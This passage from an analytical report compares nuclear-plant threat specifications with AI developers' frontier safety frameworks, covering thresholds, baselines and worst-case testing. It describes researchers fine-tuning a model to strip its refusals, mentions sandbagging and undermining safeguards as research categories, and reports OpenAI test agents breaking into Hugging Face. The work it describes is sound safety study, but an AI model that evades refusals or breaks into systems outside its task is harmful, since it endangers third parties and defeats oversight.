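4. They consult other agencies and recommend changes to the NRC's commissioners.
5. The commissioners vote.

To set the number of attackers, the analysts compared the sizes of the groups behind hundreds of attacks, including a few unusually large ones. They also had to decide what counted as one attack. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who took part on September 11, 2001. The NRC replied that one official report described that day as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. The first description implies groups of about five. The analysts concluded that several such teams would not necessarily attack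 the same plant together, and that a larger group would be more likely to be caught beforehand. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had no information that contradicted this, but stressed how little anyone knew about threats to nuclear plants.

The NRC does not intend the design basis threat to be a worst case. Like the White House's environmental council, it argues that people can always imagine something worse.

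The NRC tests a site by staging mock attacks in which a professional team tries to reach vital equipment. The team can study the site's defensive strategy and choose whether to concentrate its force or split up, so the test includes some of the adaptation that accident statistics leave out. GAO watched three of these inspections and found weaknesses in the tests. One employee's gestures before an exercise may have revealed the targets to the guards. The exercises also stopped as soon as the guards won, so inspectors often did not see how the inner defenses would perform.

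### Attacks beyond the specification

The NRC's commissioners limit the design basis threat to attacks that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. A 1967 rule, written when officials feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, already excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". But the NRC treats the two limits as separate, so an attack can exceed the design basis threat no matter who carries it out.

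The main example is an attack from the air. About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule asked for barriers of steel beams and cables around reactors, or something similar. The NRC refused to include air attack, arguing that stopping an aircraft requires military weapons and is therefore a job for the armed forces and aviation agencies. But it ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from large fires and explosions. This division is sensible because plants still prepare for the consequences of an attack that their guards cannot prevent.

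For other attacks, responsibility is less clear. Several commenters asked the NRC to state where the owner's duty ends and the government's begins. The NRC answered that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that it preferred that guards, police and federal agencies plan together. The lack of a fixed boundary allows flexibility during an emergency, but makes it harder to establish beforehand whether anyone has prepared for a particular attack. GAO warned that a plant's ability to defend itself depends on how closely the real attack resembles the specified one.

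### The 2006 review

GAO reviewed how the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2003, after September 11. It found the process "generally logical and well defined" but was more critical of what happened after the analysts made their first recommendations.

The NRC sent a draft to federal agencies, state governments and the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It argued that some of these were too unlikely, too expensive to defend against, or typical of an enemy state. Defending against one of the weapons would have initially cost each site $1 million to $7 million. The analysts then cut the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons. They kept one weapon and the violent insider despite the industry's objections.

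NRC officials said that further analysis had led to the changes. But GAO noted that the underlying intelligence had not changed, and concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence. The Department of Energy used similar intelligence for its own sites at risk of sabotage and included weapons that the NRC left out, which strengthens the concern. The watchdog group POGO went further than GAO, calling the influence "inappropriate" in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*. GAO could not establish why the analysts changed their minds, so the evidence supports a suspicion of industry influence but does not prove it.

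The commissioners also removed two weapons that their analysts considered plausible. They gave no reason in the memorandum recording the decision, and they used different criteria in their individual comments. GAO accepted that the commissioners were entitled to decide what private guards could handle, but it wanted them to record which factors they considered and how they weighed them. It also wanted a separate office to deal with the industry, so that the analysts could work without pressure.

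In its reply, the NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It said it had collected comments before finishing the analysis so that it could respond faster after September 11, and that it had since gone back to doing the analysis first. It thought detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, whose reasons were already in the voting record.

GAO later marked all its recommendations as implemented. The NRC had given another branch the job of first evaluating the industry's comments. But for the recommendation on the missing criteria, GAO pointed to the 2007 rule, in which the NRC again rejected detailed criteria, so that recommendation remains unmet in substance.

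Regulators can also require different levels of protection against the same attacker. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed to keep the design basis threat but drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each reactor. With the NRC's prior approval, an owner could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces. Owners could also choose to meet a dose limit on any release of radiation instead of having to prevent serious damage to the reactor core. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

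In its statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that this would permit attacks with worse consequences than the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC answers that existing reactors can comply by continuing to prevent core damage, but it would no longer require every owner to do so. A specification of the attacker is therefore incomplete unless it also states what the defenders must prevent.

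### The attackers that AI developers assume

AI developers describe attackers much more briefly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into risk tiers by whom they could help and with what. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework used similar categories.

| Framework | Less capable attacker | More capable attacker |
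|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | Novice with a basic technical background | Expert developing a new kind of threat |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | Small organization | None named; the model can work without human help |
| Anthropic (2025), weapons of mass destruction | Person or group with a basic technical background | Moderately resourced state program |
| Google DeepMind (2025), weapons of mass destruction | Actor with low to medium resources | None named |
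| Meta (2025), biological and chemical weapons | Actor with low or moderate skill | Highly skilled actor |

None of these descriptions includes a budget or a deadline. A "novice" could be one person with a free weekend or ten people with a year and a rented laboratory, and the ten could get much further with the same model. The descriptions also mix skill with resources, even though a wealthy novice can hire an expert and an expert may have no money.

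This vagueness is part of a wider problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on undefined words such as "severe". The scores cover only what companies have published, so a company may keep a more detailed specification private, as the NRC does. But the NRC at least publishes the categories that its restricted documents describe in detail.

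Developers justify leaving out an attacker or a weapon by arguing either that it poses little risk or that they can't assess it. OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical weapons and sets nuclear ones aside for further research. It argues that a bomb requires classified knowledge, specialized equipment and nuclear material that is hard to obtain, and that nobody can study the question fully without classified information. The physical barriers are a good reason to expect little harm from novices, but the secrecy only explains why OpenAI can't check the risk, which a government laboratory could do.

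The security standard against model theft in Anthropic's 2025 policy did not cover state programs that specifically targeted the company. The policy's justification was that testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm. This is a better form of exclusion because test results could overturn it.

### Strong attackers and weak attackers

Most of these choices rest on two arguments. The first is that a developer can ignore strong attackers because they gain little from a model and would defeat its safeguards anyway. The second is that weak attackers deserve most of the attention because there are more of them, although the harm they can do is limited by the steps they can't complete without the model.

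Both arguments depend on how much the model adds. For a given type of attacker, the added harm per year is:

Added harm = A × (q₁ − q₀) × H

A is the number of attempts per year, q₀ and q₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, and H is the harm from a successful attack. With invented numbers:

| Attacker | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Deaths per success | Added deaths per year |
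|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State program | 0.1 | 80% | 81% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Trained group | 1 | 5% | 15% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Novices | 100 | 0% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |

In this example, the state program gains only one percentage point, yet it adds as many deaths as all the novices combined because its attacks are much larger. The trained group adds the most because it already has people who can do the practical work, and the model supplies the expertise they lack. If a better model raised the novices' chance of success to 1%, they would add as many deaths as the trained group. More novices would probably try as well, because the number of attempts depends partly on the chance of success.

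The claim that strong attackers gain little from AI is plausible for weapons that states already know how to make. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because even a skilled intelligence service could use a model such as OpenAI's Astra to search far more software for vulnerabilities than its own staff could.

Some strong attackers probably would defeat any safeguard. A state that stole a model could run it on its own computers, where the developer's monitoring and account bans would have no effect. But the NRC's treatment of air attacks shows that a defender still has responsibilities when it can't stop an attack. A developer that can't stop a theft can still slow it, detect it and warn the government. It should also find out which agency, if any, has agreed to deal with the attackers it leaves out of its specification, because it can't assume that the government is already defending against them,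 as a reactor owner can with air attacks.

Some attacks require rare materials or practical skill, which limits what weak attackers can do. This limit offers less protection when the whole attack takes place on computers, and it can disappear as models improve. OpenAI's highest biological tier covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could complete the engineering or synthesis of a dangerous agent without a person. A developer that relies on the limit should name the step the attacker can't complete and check whether a new tool, a hired specialist or a second model could do it instead.

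A safety case needs to cover at least two attackers: the least capable one who could succeed only with the model's help, and the most capable one who would still gain materially from it. It should also cover any group in between that lacks only what the model can provide. OpenAI's biological tiers leave a gap between novices who make known weapons and experts who develop new ones. An expert group that uses the model to make a known weapon faster appears only in the lowest tier, where the help is minor.

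### A template for the specification

A developer can write one short specification for each attacker. The people who draft it should not be responsible for the product's launch, and executives who weaken it should record their reasons. These two rules would address both of GAO's complaints. The developer can withhold details that would help an attacker, as long as an outside reviewer sees them. The example below describes the gang from the blackout scenario.

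| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The harm the attacker wants and the risks they accept | Black out a city for ransom; unwilling to be caught |
| Skill | Number of people, their training and what they lack | Six people; experienced in ransomware but not in power systems |
| Money | Total budget, including hired help | $200,000 |
| Time | How long they can prepare and how often they can retry | Six months; unlimited rewording of requests |
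| Access to the model | Accounts, tools, ability to modify the model, and response to bans | Paid accounts, replaced after each ban; no copy of the model itself |
| Inside help | Who helps, where they work and what they do | One contractor at the power company supplies documents; nobody at the developer |
| Review date | A fixed date and the events that bring it forward | In six months, or sooner if the model gains new tools or a real attack exceeds any entry above |

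## Turning threat scenarios into AI capability thresholds

A profile of a gang that wants to black out a city describes who might attack, but the developer also needs to know whether a particular model would help the gang succeed. To find out, the developer has to identify something the gang can't do without help, choose how to measure that ability in a model, and decide in advance how much of it calls for stronger safeguards. A mistake in any of these steps can mean that even a thorough test measures the wrong thing.

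### From a catastrophe to a test score

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how AI companies derive thresholds from catastrophic scenarios. The forum is an industry body whose members at the time included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask what a model would have to contribute. They can also start with something models do well and ask how it could lead to harm. The forum favors combining the two approaches. Working only backward from known disasters will miss abilities with unexpected uses, and starting only from abilities may produce a list of hundreds of minor misuses.

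OpenAI has published enough about biological weapons for outsiders to follow every step. The account below draws on its Preparedness Framework and on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release of Astra:

1. The outcome is a terrorist attack with a known biological or chemical agent. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
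2. The pathway has five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent.
3. The model would matter most in the laboratory. OpenAI suspects that novices get stuck there because they lack the hands-on knowledge needed to fix a failed experiment.
4. The ability to measure is therefore troubleshooting, and OpenAI tests it with four sets of questions about laboratory work.
5. A model reaches the threshold, called "High", if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. For each test, OpenAI also picks a score that suggests a model may have reached this level. On three of the tests, it is roughly the score that only one human expert in five exceeds.

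The tests compare the model with experts, but the threshold is about novices. A model that diagnoses a failed experiment better than most virologists may still be unable to teach a beginner to carry out an experiment. OpenAI presents its view of the laboratory as a hypothesis and says studies of people working in real laboratories could change its conclusion.

The scores for the next level, "Critical", have even less support. This level covers new biological threats, so OpenAI tests skills such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein. OpenAI concedes that choosing a score is difficult for three of the four tests, and it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Such scores can give the same false sense of certainty that the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers feared from numerical limits for reactor sites.

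A threshold gives reliable warning only if every route to the harm requires the ability it measures. In February 2025, Google DeepMind defined its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubt that such a set always exists. They wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They argue that a model might be able to engineer a pathogen through deep practical knowledge of biology, the ability to learn any skill, or a talent for planning and delegating. A developer that tests only for knowledge of biology would miss a model that is mediocre at the subject but can manage biologists well enough to engineer the pathogen.

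### OpenAI's levels

At High, a model significantly increases an existing danger. At Critical, it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a goal alone |
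| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Does AI research better than any human, or sustains progress at five times the speed of 2024 |

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet new laws. It repeats the biological and cyber levels almost word for word as tiers 2 and 3, with a tier 1 below them for models that add little. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

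The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes both cyber levels. It calls High vague and points out that a model might help human hackers enormously before it automates anything. The blackout scenario supports this criticism. The gang directs every stage itself, so a model that made its members ten times faster might still fall short of High. The commentary also calls Critical an extremely high threshold, but Astra reached it less than a year and a half after OpenAI published the definition.

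### Filtering the scenarios

In February 2025, Meta began with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, described how an attacker might cause each one, and identified the abilities essential to the attack. It then rated a model by how far the model would enable the attack in the setting where Meta planned to release it. The same model might therefore be acceptable on Meta's own servers but not as a free download that anyone could modify.

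Meta considered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI adopted similar criteria two months later, crediting Meta for part of the idea, and added that the danger must be measurable. The Frontier Model Forum lists four comparable features, including a "credible pathway to extreme harm".

| Filter | Lets in | Shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible, or credible | Attacks whose steps analysts can describe, even unlikely ones | Harms whose route nobody has worked out |
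| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Laboratory troubleshooting, writing attack software | Dangers for which nobody has a good test |
| Severe, or catastrophic | A pandemic, the collapse of a national power grid | The blackout that kills 60 people and costs $400 million |
| Net new | Novices making weapons that used to require experts | Attacks that are just as easy and cheap without AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The release of a contagious agent | Slow harms that society has time to correct |

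The forum's test of credibility resembles the American environmental rule of 1986. A risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, but developers should avoid becoming "overly speculative". Unlike the 1986 rule, the forum's test does not specify what evidence makes a pathway credible, so two companies could apply it correctly to the same scenario and disagree.

The severity filter also varies. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage would meet the forum's minimum, which is in the tens of billions, but not the minimum in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is in the hundreds of billions. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI counts any harm above $1 billion, to match the law. The difference matters less than it seems, because the filters select areas of ability rather than single attacks. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity because the worst attacks would qualify, and its safeguards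 against those should stop many smaller attacks too.

"Measurable" is the hardest filter to defend, since a danger can be just as serious when no test for it exists. OpenAI puts some of the abilities that fail its filters into "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. The five categories are working for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and spreading without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. The first four involve a model acting on its own. OpenAI's filters therefore favor scenarios with a human attacker, probably because these are easier to describe and test. OpenAI does attach some consequences to scenarios in which a model acts on its own. For example, if a model that is already at High or Critical turns out to be able to undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show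 that its safeguards would still hold.

### The case of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had thresholds for persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped them. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which require a specific kind of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company still bans political manipulation and investigates influence campaigns.

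*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, acknowledges that society has a part to play but expresses doubt that it could cope with a model persuasive enough to meet OpenAI's old Critical threshold. It also argues that a company should track a danger long before it becomes a problem. The second argument is stronger because, even if current models are far from the old threshold, a company that has stopped measuring persuasiveness would not know when they got close.

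In March 2025 Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but left persuasion out of its commitments because the company did not understand the ability well enough. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. The European Union's code of practice then put the subject back on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and has set no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for an influence campaign run through OpenAI's own service, where staff can see the accounts involved, but monitoring would not help once people could download the model.

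### Comparing the companies

Companies revise these rules often. The table gives OpenAI's rules as it applied them in September 2026 and the other companies' rules as they stood in the first half of 2025.

| Company | How it selects scenarios | What it compares a model with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five filters | Tools of 2021 for novices making weapons; its own research in 2024 for self-improvement |
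| Anthropic | Maps the likeliest and most consequential threats and argues that no substantial one is missing | What was possible in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Analyzes the main foreseeable paths to severe harm | May relax security if widely available models are just as capable |
| Meta | Starts from catastrophic outcomes and applies four filters | Existing tools, including other frontier models |

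Anthropic set itself the hardest task, because it had to argue that it had overlooked nothing important. Collman and colleagues cite persuasion as an obvious counterexample. They argue that Anthropic could have excluded persuasion by showing that the risk was low, but not by saying that nobody understood it.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether a danger is "net new" depends on what the developer compares the model with. OpenAI and Meta both measure marginal risk, but OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. It compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Meta compared its models with whatever already existed, including rival models, so its baseline changed as new tools and models came out.

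Suppose a developer counts help as meaningful if it raises a group's chance of making a weapon by at least half. With the tools of 2021, the chance is 1%. Each new model then raises it by 40%. After n models the chance is:

rₙ = r₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

Here r₀ is the starting chance and g is the increase with each model, so the fifth model brings the chance to 1% × 1.4⁵, or 5.4%.

| Model | Chance of success | Increase over 2021 | Increase over the previous model |
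|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 2.0% | 96% | 40% |
| Third | 2.7% | 174% | 40% |
| Fourth | 3.8% | 284% | 40% |
| Fifth | 5.4% | 438% | 40% |

The second model crosses the threshold when compared with the 2021 baseline, but no model crosses it when each is compared with the one before, even though the group is now more than five times as likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Several companies can produce it without any of them releasing a model that looks dangerous, because each can use the others' latest models as its baseline. A careless company can also raise the baseline for everyone with a single release.

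A fixed baseline has different drawbacks. If anyone can already download a model that gives novices the same help, withholding an equally capable one protects nobody and deprives legitimate users. The forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company keeping to an old standard may fall behind less careful rivals. The comparison also gets harder to test every year, because an experimenter measuring how novices would do with the tools of 2021 now has to keep them away from the AI built into ordinary search engines.

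Most companies therefore leave themselves an exception. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception and a promise to press for regulation. These conditions slow the decline in standards but don't stop it, since the least careful company still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. The condition about overall risk has the same weakness that critics found in Farmer's limits for reactor accidents, which is that events can be acceptable individually but unacceptable together.

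Google DeepMind's exception was looser. The company could lower security for a model no more capable than widely available ones, as long as those models had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". But a widely available model released a few months earlier may not have had time to cause any harm.

A developer can avoid most of this trouble by using the two baselines for different decisions. The fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because a rival's release can't change the answer. The developer can then use the moving baseline to decide whether withholding the model would do any good. OpenAI and Anthropic roughly followed this order in 2025. Meta applied the moving baseline first, through its "net new" filter, so it could stop considering a danger as soon as another company had created it.

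### Acting before the evidence is complete

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, and some developers then treat the model as if it had. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards designed for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer say that the model clearly fell short, as earlier models had. OpenAI also treats a model as having reached a threshold when it is "unable to rule out" that it has, even without direct evidence.

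The case for the rule depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and B the expected harm they would prevent if it is. The safeguards are worth their cost when:

p × B > C, or p > C / B

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm if the model has the dangerous capability. The developer should then use them as soon as p, the probability that the model has that capability, exceeds 5%. A developer that waited until p reached, say, 95% would leave the model unprotected in many cases where the expected benefit of safeguards far exceeded their cost.

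The "cannot rule out" rule also needs a level of confidence, because nobody can rule anything out completely. In the example, a model is safe enough to exempt once p falls below 5%. Without such a figure, a company can be strict with one model and lenient with the next. Collman and colleagues made this complaint about Google DeepMind, and said the company could easily resolve it by stating the level it had in mind.

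OpenAI describes a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or prompts may bring out more. But it also uses low scores to conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold, which is justified only if the scores are well below the danger level. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards for biology because it fell short on all four of the relevant tests. Astra fell far short on most of them, but it scored 0.528 on one where the mark was 0.600. OpenAI refers to safety margins in its Frontier Governance Framework without saying how large they should be.

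Precaution can also reduce the incentive to investigate. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology "precautionarily" because it passed the chosen score on three of four tests. It passed one of those three only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and two of the three may now be too easy to distinguish between models. OpenAI already has High safeguards in place for biology, so it loses little by keeping the label, while laboratory studies to test whether the model helps novices might be expensive. Until OpenAI runs such studies, nobody will know whether it does.

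### Astra

The rule is much more burdensome at the Critical level, where a company may have to stop work on its best model. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any work that did not meet the new requirements.

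On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The most persuasive evidence came from experts who tested it on well-protected software. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and used them to break out of the browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough and released Astra two days later. At first, it restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

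The precaution was right in this case because the model turned out to be as capable as OpenAI feared. If the company had waited for firm evidence, the stricter controls would have started up to 25 days later, while Astra was already in use inside the company. But one correct alarm is weak evidence of how often the rule will produce false alarms, and OpenAI had strong test results in this case.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warned users that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Some of that work is defensive, and a security team that can't use Astra to find its own flaws is more exposed to an attacker with a different model, so excessive caution about cyberattacks can make them easier. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about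 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. The rule did not cause all of these burdens, because OpenAI introduced some of the controls, and a two-week pause in certain training, after its test agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July.

The episode also tested OpenAI's framework. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update was finished. eWeek reported on August 19 that OpenAI was still preparing the new version, and at the end of September OpenAI was also still working on a framework for safety cases in training. OpenAI specified new controls in August, but it wrote them within weeks, when the model already existed and a release was planned. A company that agrees on its Critical safeguards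 before it needs them can judge them with less pressure to proceed.

### Ability and risk

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, how many of them intend harm, and how well the safeguards work. The same model could pose very different risks if it were available to ten million anonymous users instead of ten vetted laboratories.

The Frontier Model Forum says companies use two thresholds in sequence. The first is based on capability and determines whether a model needs closer attention. The second is based on the risk that remains after safeguards are in place and determines whether the company may release the model or continue training it. EPA uses its worst-case scenario to sort chemical plants in a similar way. It makes sense to start with capability because a developer can measure it before release, when there are no attacks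 to count.

The answer would be more convincing if the second threshold were as clear as the first. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. In early 2025 Collman and colleagues found that none of the five company frameworks they reviewed provided for estimating probabilities. OpenAI has since said it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But the framework contains no such estimates, so outsiders can't check whether the remaining risk is small.

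### Harms that nobody has modeled

Collman and colleagues object most strongly to the plausibility filters. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it can't detect yet. They argue that company frameworks deal mainly with the first task and almost ignore the third. A harm without a known pathway gets no threshold and no test, and the company proceeds as if the risk were zero.

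They add that a nearly complete list may protect very little. A capable adversary looks for attacks the list misses, so covering 99% of the possible attacks could stop only 1% of the actual ones. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a threshold on the list has probably gained dangerous abilities that are not on it.

The forum replies that developers have little evidence about possible pathways and must avoid speculation. Some of its members also consult outside experts and study how people use released models, so they can add new dangers to the list. This is a reasonable way to design tests, since nobody can write a test for a harm that nobody has described. But developers can also use safeguards that don't depend on describing the harm first, such as releasing a model to a few users, watching for unexpected behavior, and keeping the ability to withdraw it. They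 could also treat any crossed threshold as a reason to search for dangers beyond the list.

Collman and colleagues go further, asking companies to estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has identified, and to stop if it exceeds the benefits. They accept that the estimate may be a guess. The dispute over failed reactor shutdowns suggests that such a guess would be a poor basis for a decision. Publishing it could still be useful, because the company would have to admit that the risk outside its list is greater than zero. The essay also overstates how readily older industries assume they have missed something. French regulators, for example, did not foresee the explosion in Toulouse.

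The essay reviews OpenAI's 2023 framework, so some of its criticism is out of date. The 2025 version includes several poorly understood dangers in its Research Categories, but the filters still work as the essay describes.

### Practical barriers

Other skeptics think thresholds exaggerate the danger. A terrorist who learns how to make a weapon must still obtain materials, do the work without being caught, and release the agent effectively. If an attack has three steps, its chance of success is:

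P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Each p is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones are done. Suppose each is 10%, so that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A model that raises the chance of completing the middle step to 90% makes success nine times as likely, but the overall chance of success is still only 0.9%. A company that looked only at the middle step could easily overestimate the threat.

Such barriers are part of why OpenAI sets nuclear weapons aside. For biology, it bases its High threshold on the help a model gives a novice, whether or not the novice could complete the other steps. OpenAI can defend this difference by arguing that a biological attack needs no material as closely guarded as uranium or plutonium. An early threshold also gives the company time to build safeguards before the remaining barriers weaken.

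Under the same formula, a model that raises the chance of success at each of the three steps from 10% to 25% raises the overall chance to 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for the model that dramatically improves only the middle step. None of the three increases looks like a breakthrough, so a developer that tests only the middle step, with a threshold of 50%, would release the more dangerous model and hold back the safer one.

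## Choosing test conditions: strongest misuse or typical misuse

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues asked it a set of questions about biological threats, and it scored about zero because it refused to answer (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They then trained a copy to comply and to search the web. The copy outscored human experts, who got roughly 20%.

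Both scores are accurate. The first shows what an ordinary user would get from the released model, and the second is closer to what a skilled attacker could get. A developer who has chosen a scenario and a threshold still has to decide which to measure.

### How hard to push the model

Testers use the word "elicitation" for the prompts, tools and further training that bring out the most a model can do.

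| Test condition | What the tester does | Whose misuse it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | Uses the model as customers will, with refusals and filters on | An ordinary user who gives up when refused |
| No refusals | Trains the model to comply, or finds prompts that get around its refusals | A user with a prompt that works |
| Added tools | Adds web search, a computer terminal or software that combines many attempts | A user who can build software around the model |
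| Further training | Trains the model on the harmful task itself | A skilled team with its own data, money and a copy of the model |

A low score on the released product can mean that the model lacks the ability or only that it refused. Testing the model with refusals removed shows which explanation is right. This matters because attackers often find ways around refusals.

Each row of the table takes more skill and money than the one above, so fewer attackers could reproduce the result. The third row best fits the gang that wants to black out a city, because it has paid accounts but no copy of the model. A test with further training would probably overstate the danger. However, some companies let customers train a model further while it stays on the company's servers, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can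 override the model's safety training this way.

### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the part of an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models using OpenAI's own best methods. They studied biology and cybersecurity but not AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold there.

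The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability did not suffer. The researchers then trained a copy for each subject. The biology copy practiced with a web browser on specialist material, including laboratory procedures that contained deliberate mistakes. The cybersecurity copy practiced on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

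The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold. The biology comparison also included three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download.

The trained copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, which an attacker could probably do for much less than the full budget.

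The training barely improved cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless it had hints. The trained copy mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points.

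They also estimated what an attacker could gain by retrying, with a formula that allows for attempts that resemble one another:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and α measures how independent they are. If p is 10% and the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. If α is 0.5, that falls to 28%, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker who searches public software for flaws offline, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live network.

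### How OpenAI used the result

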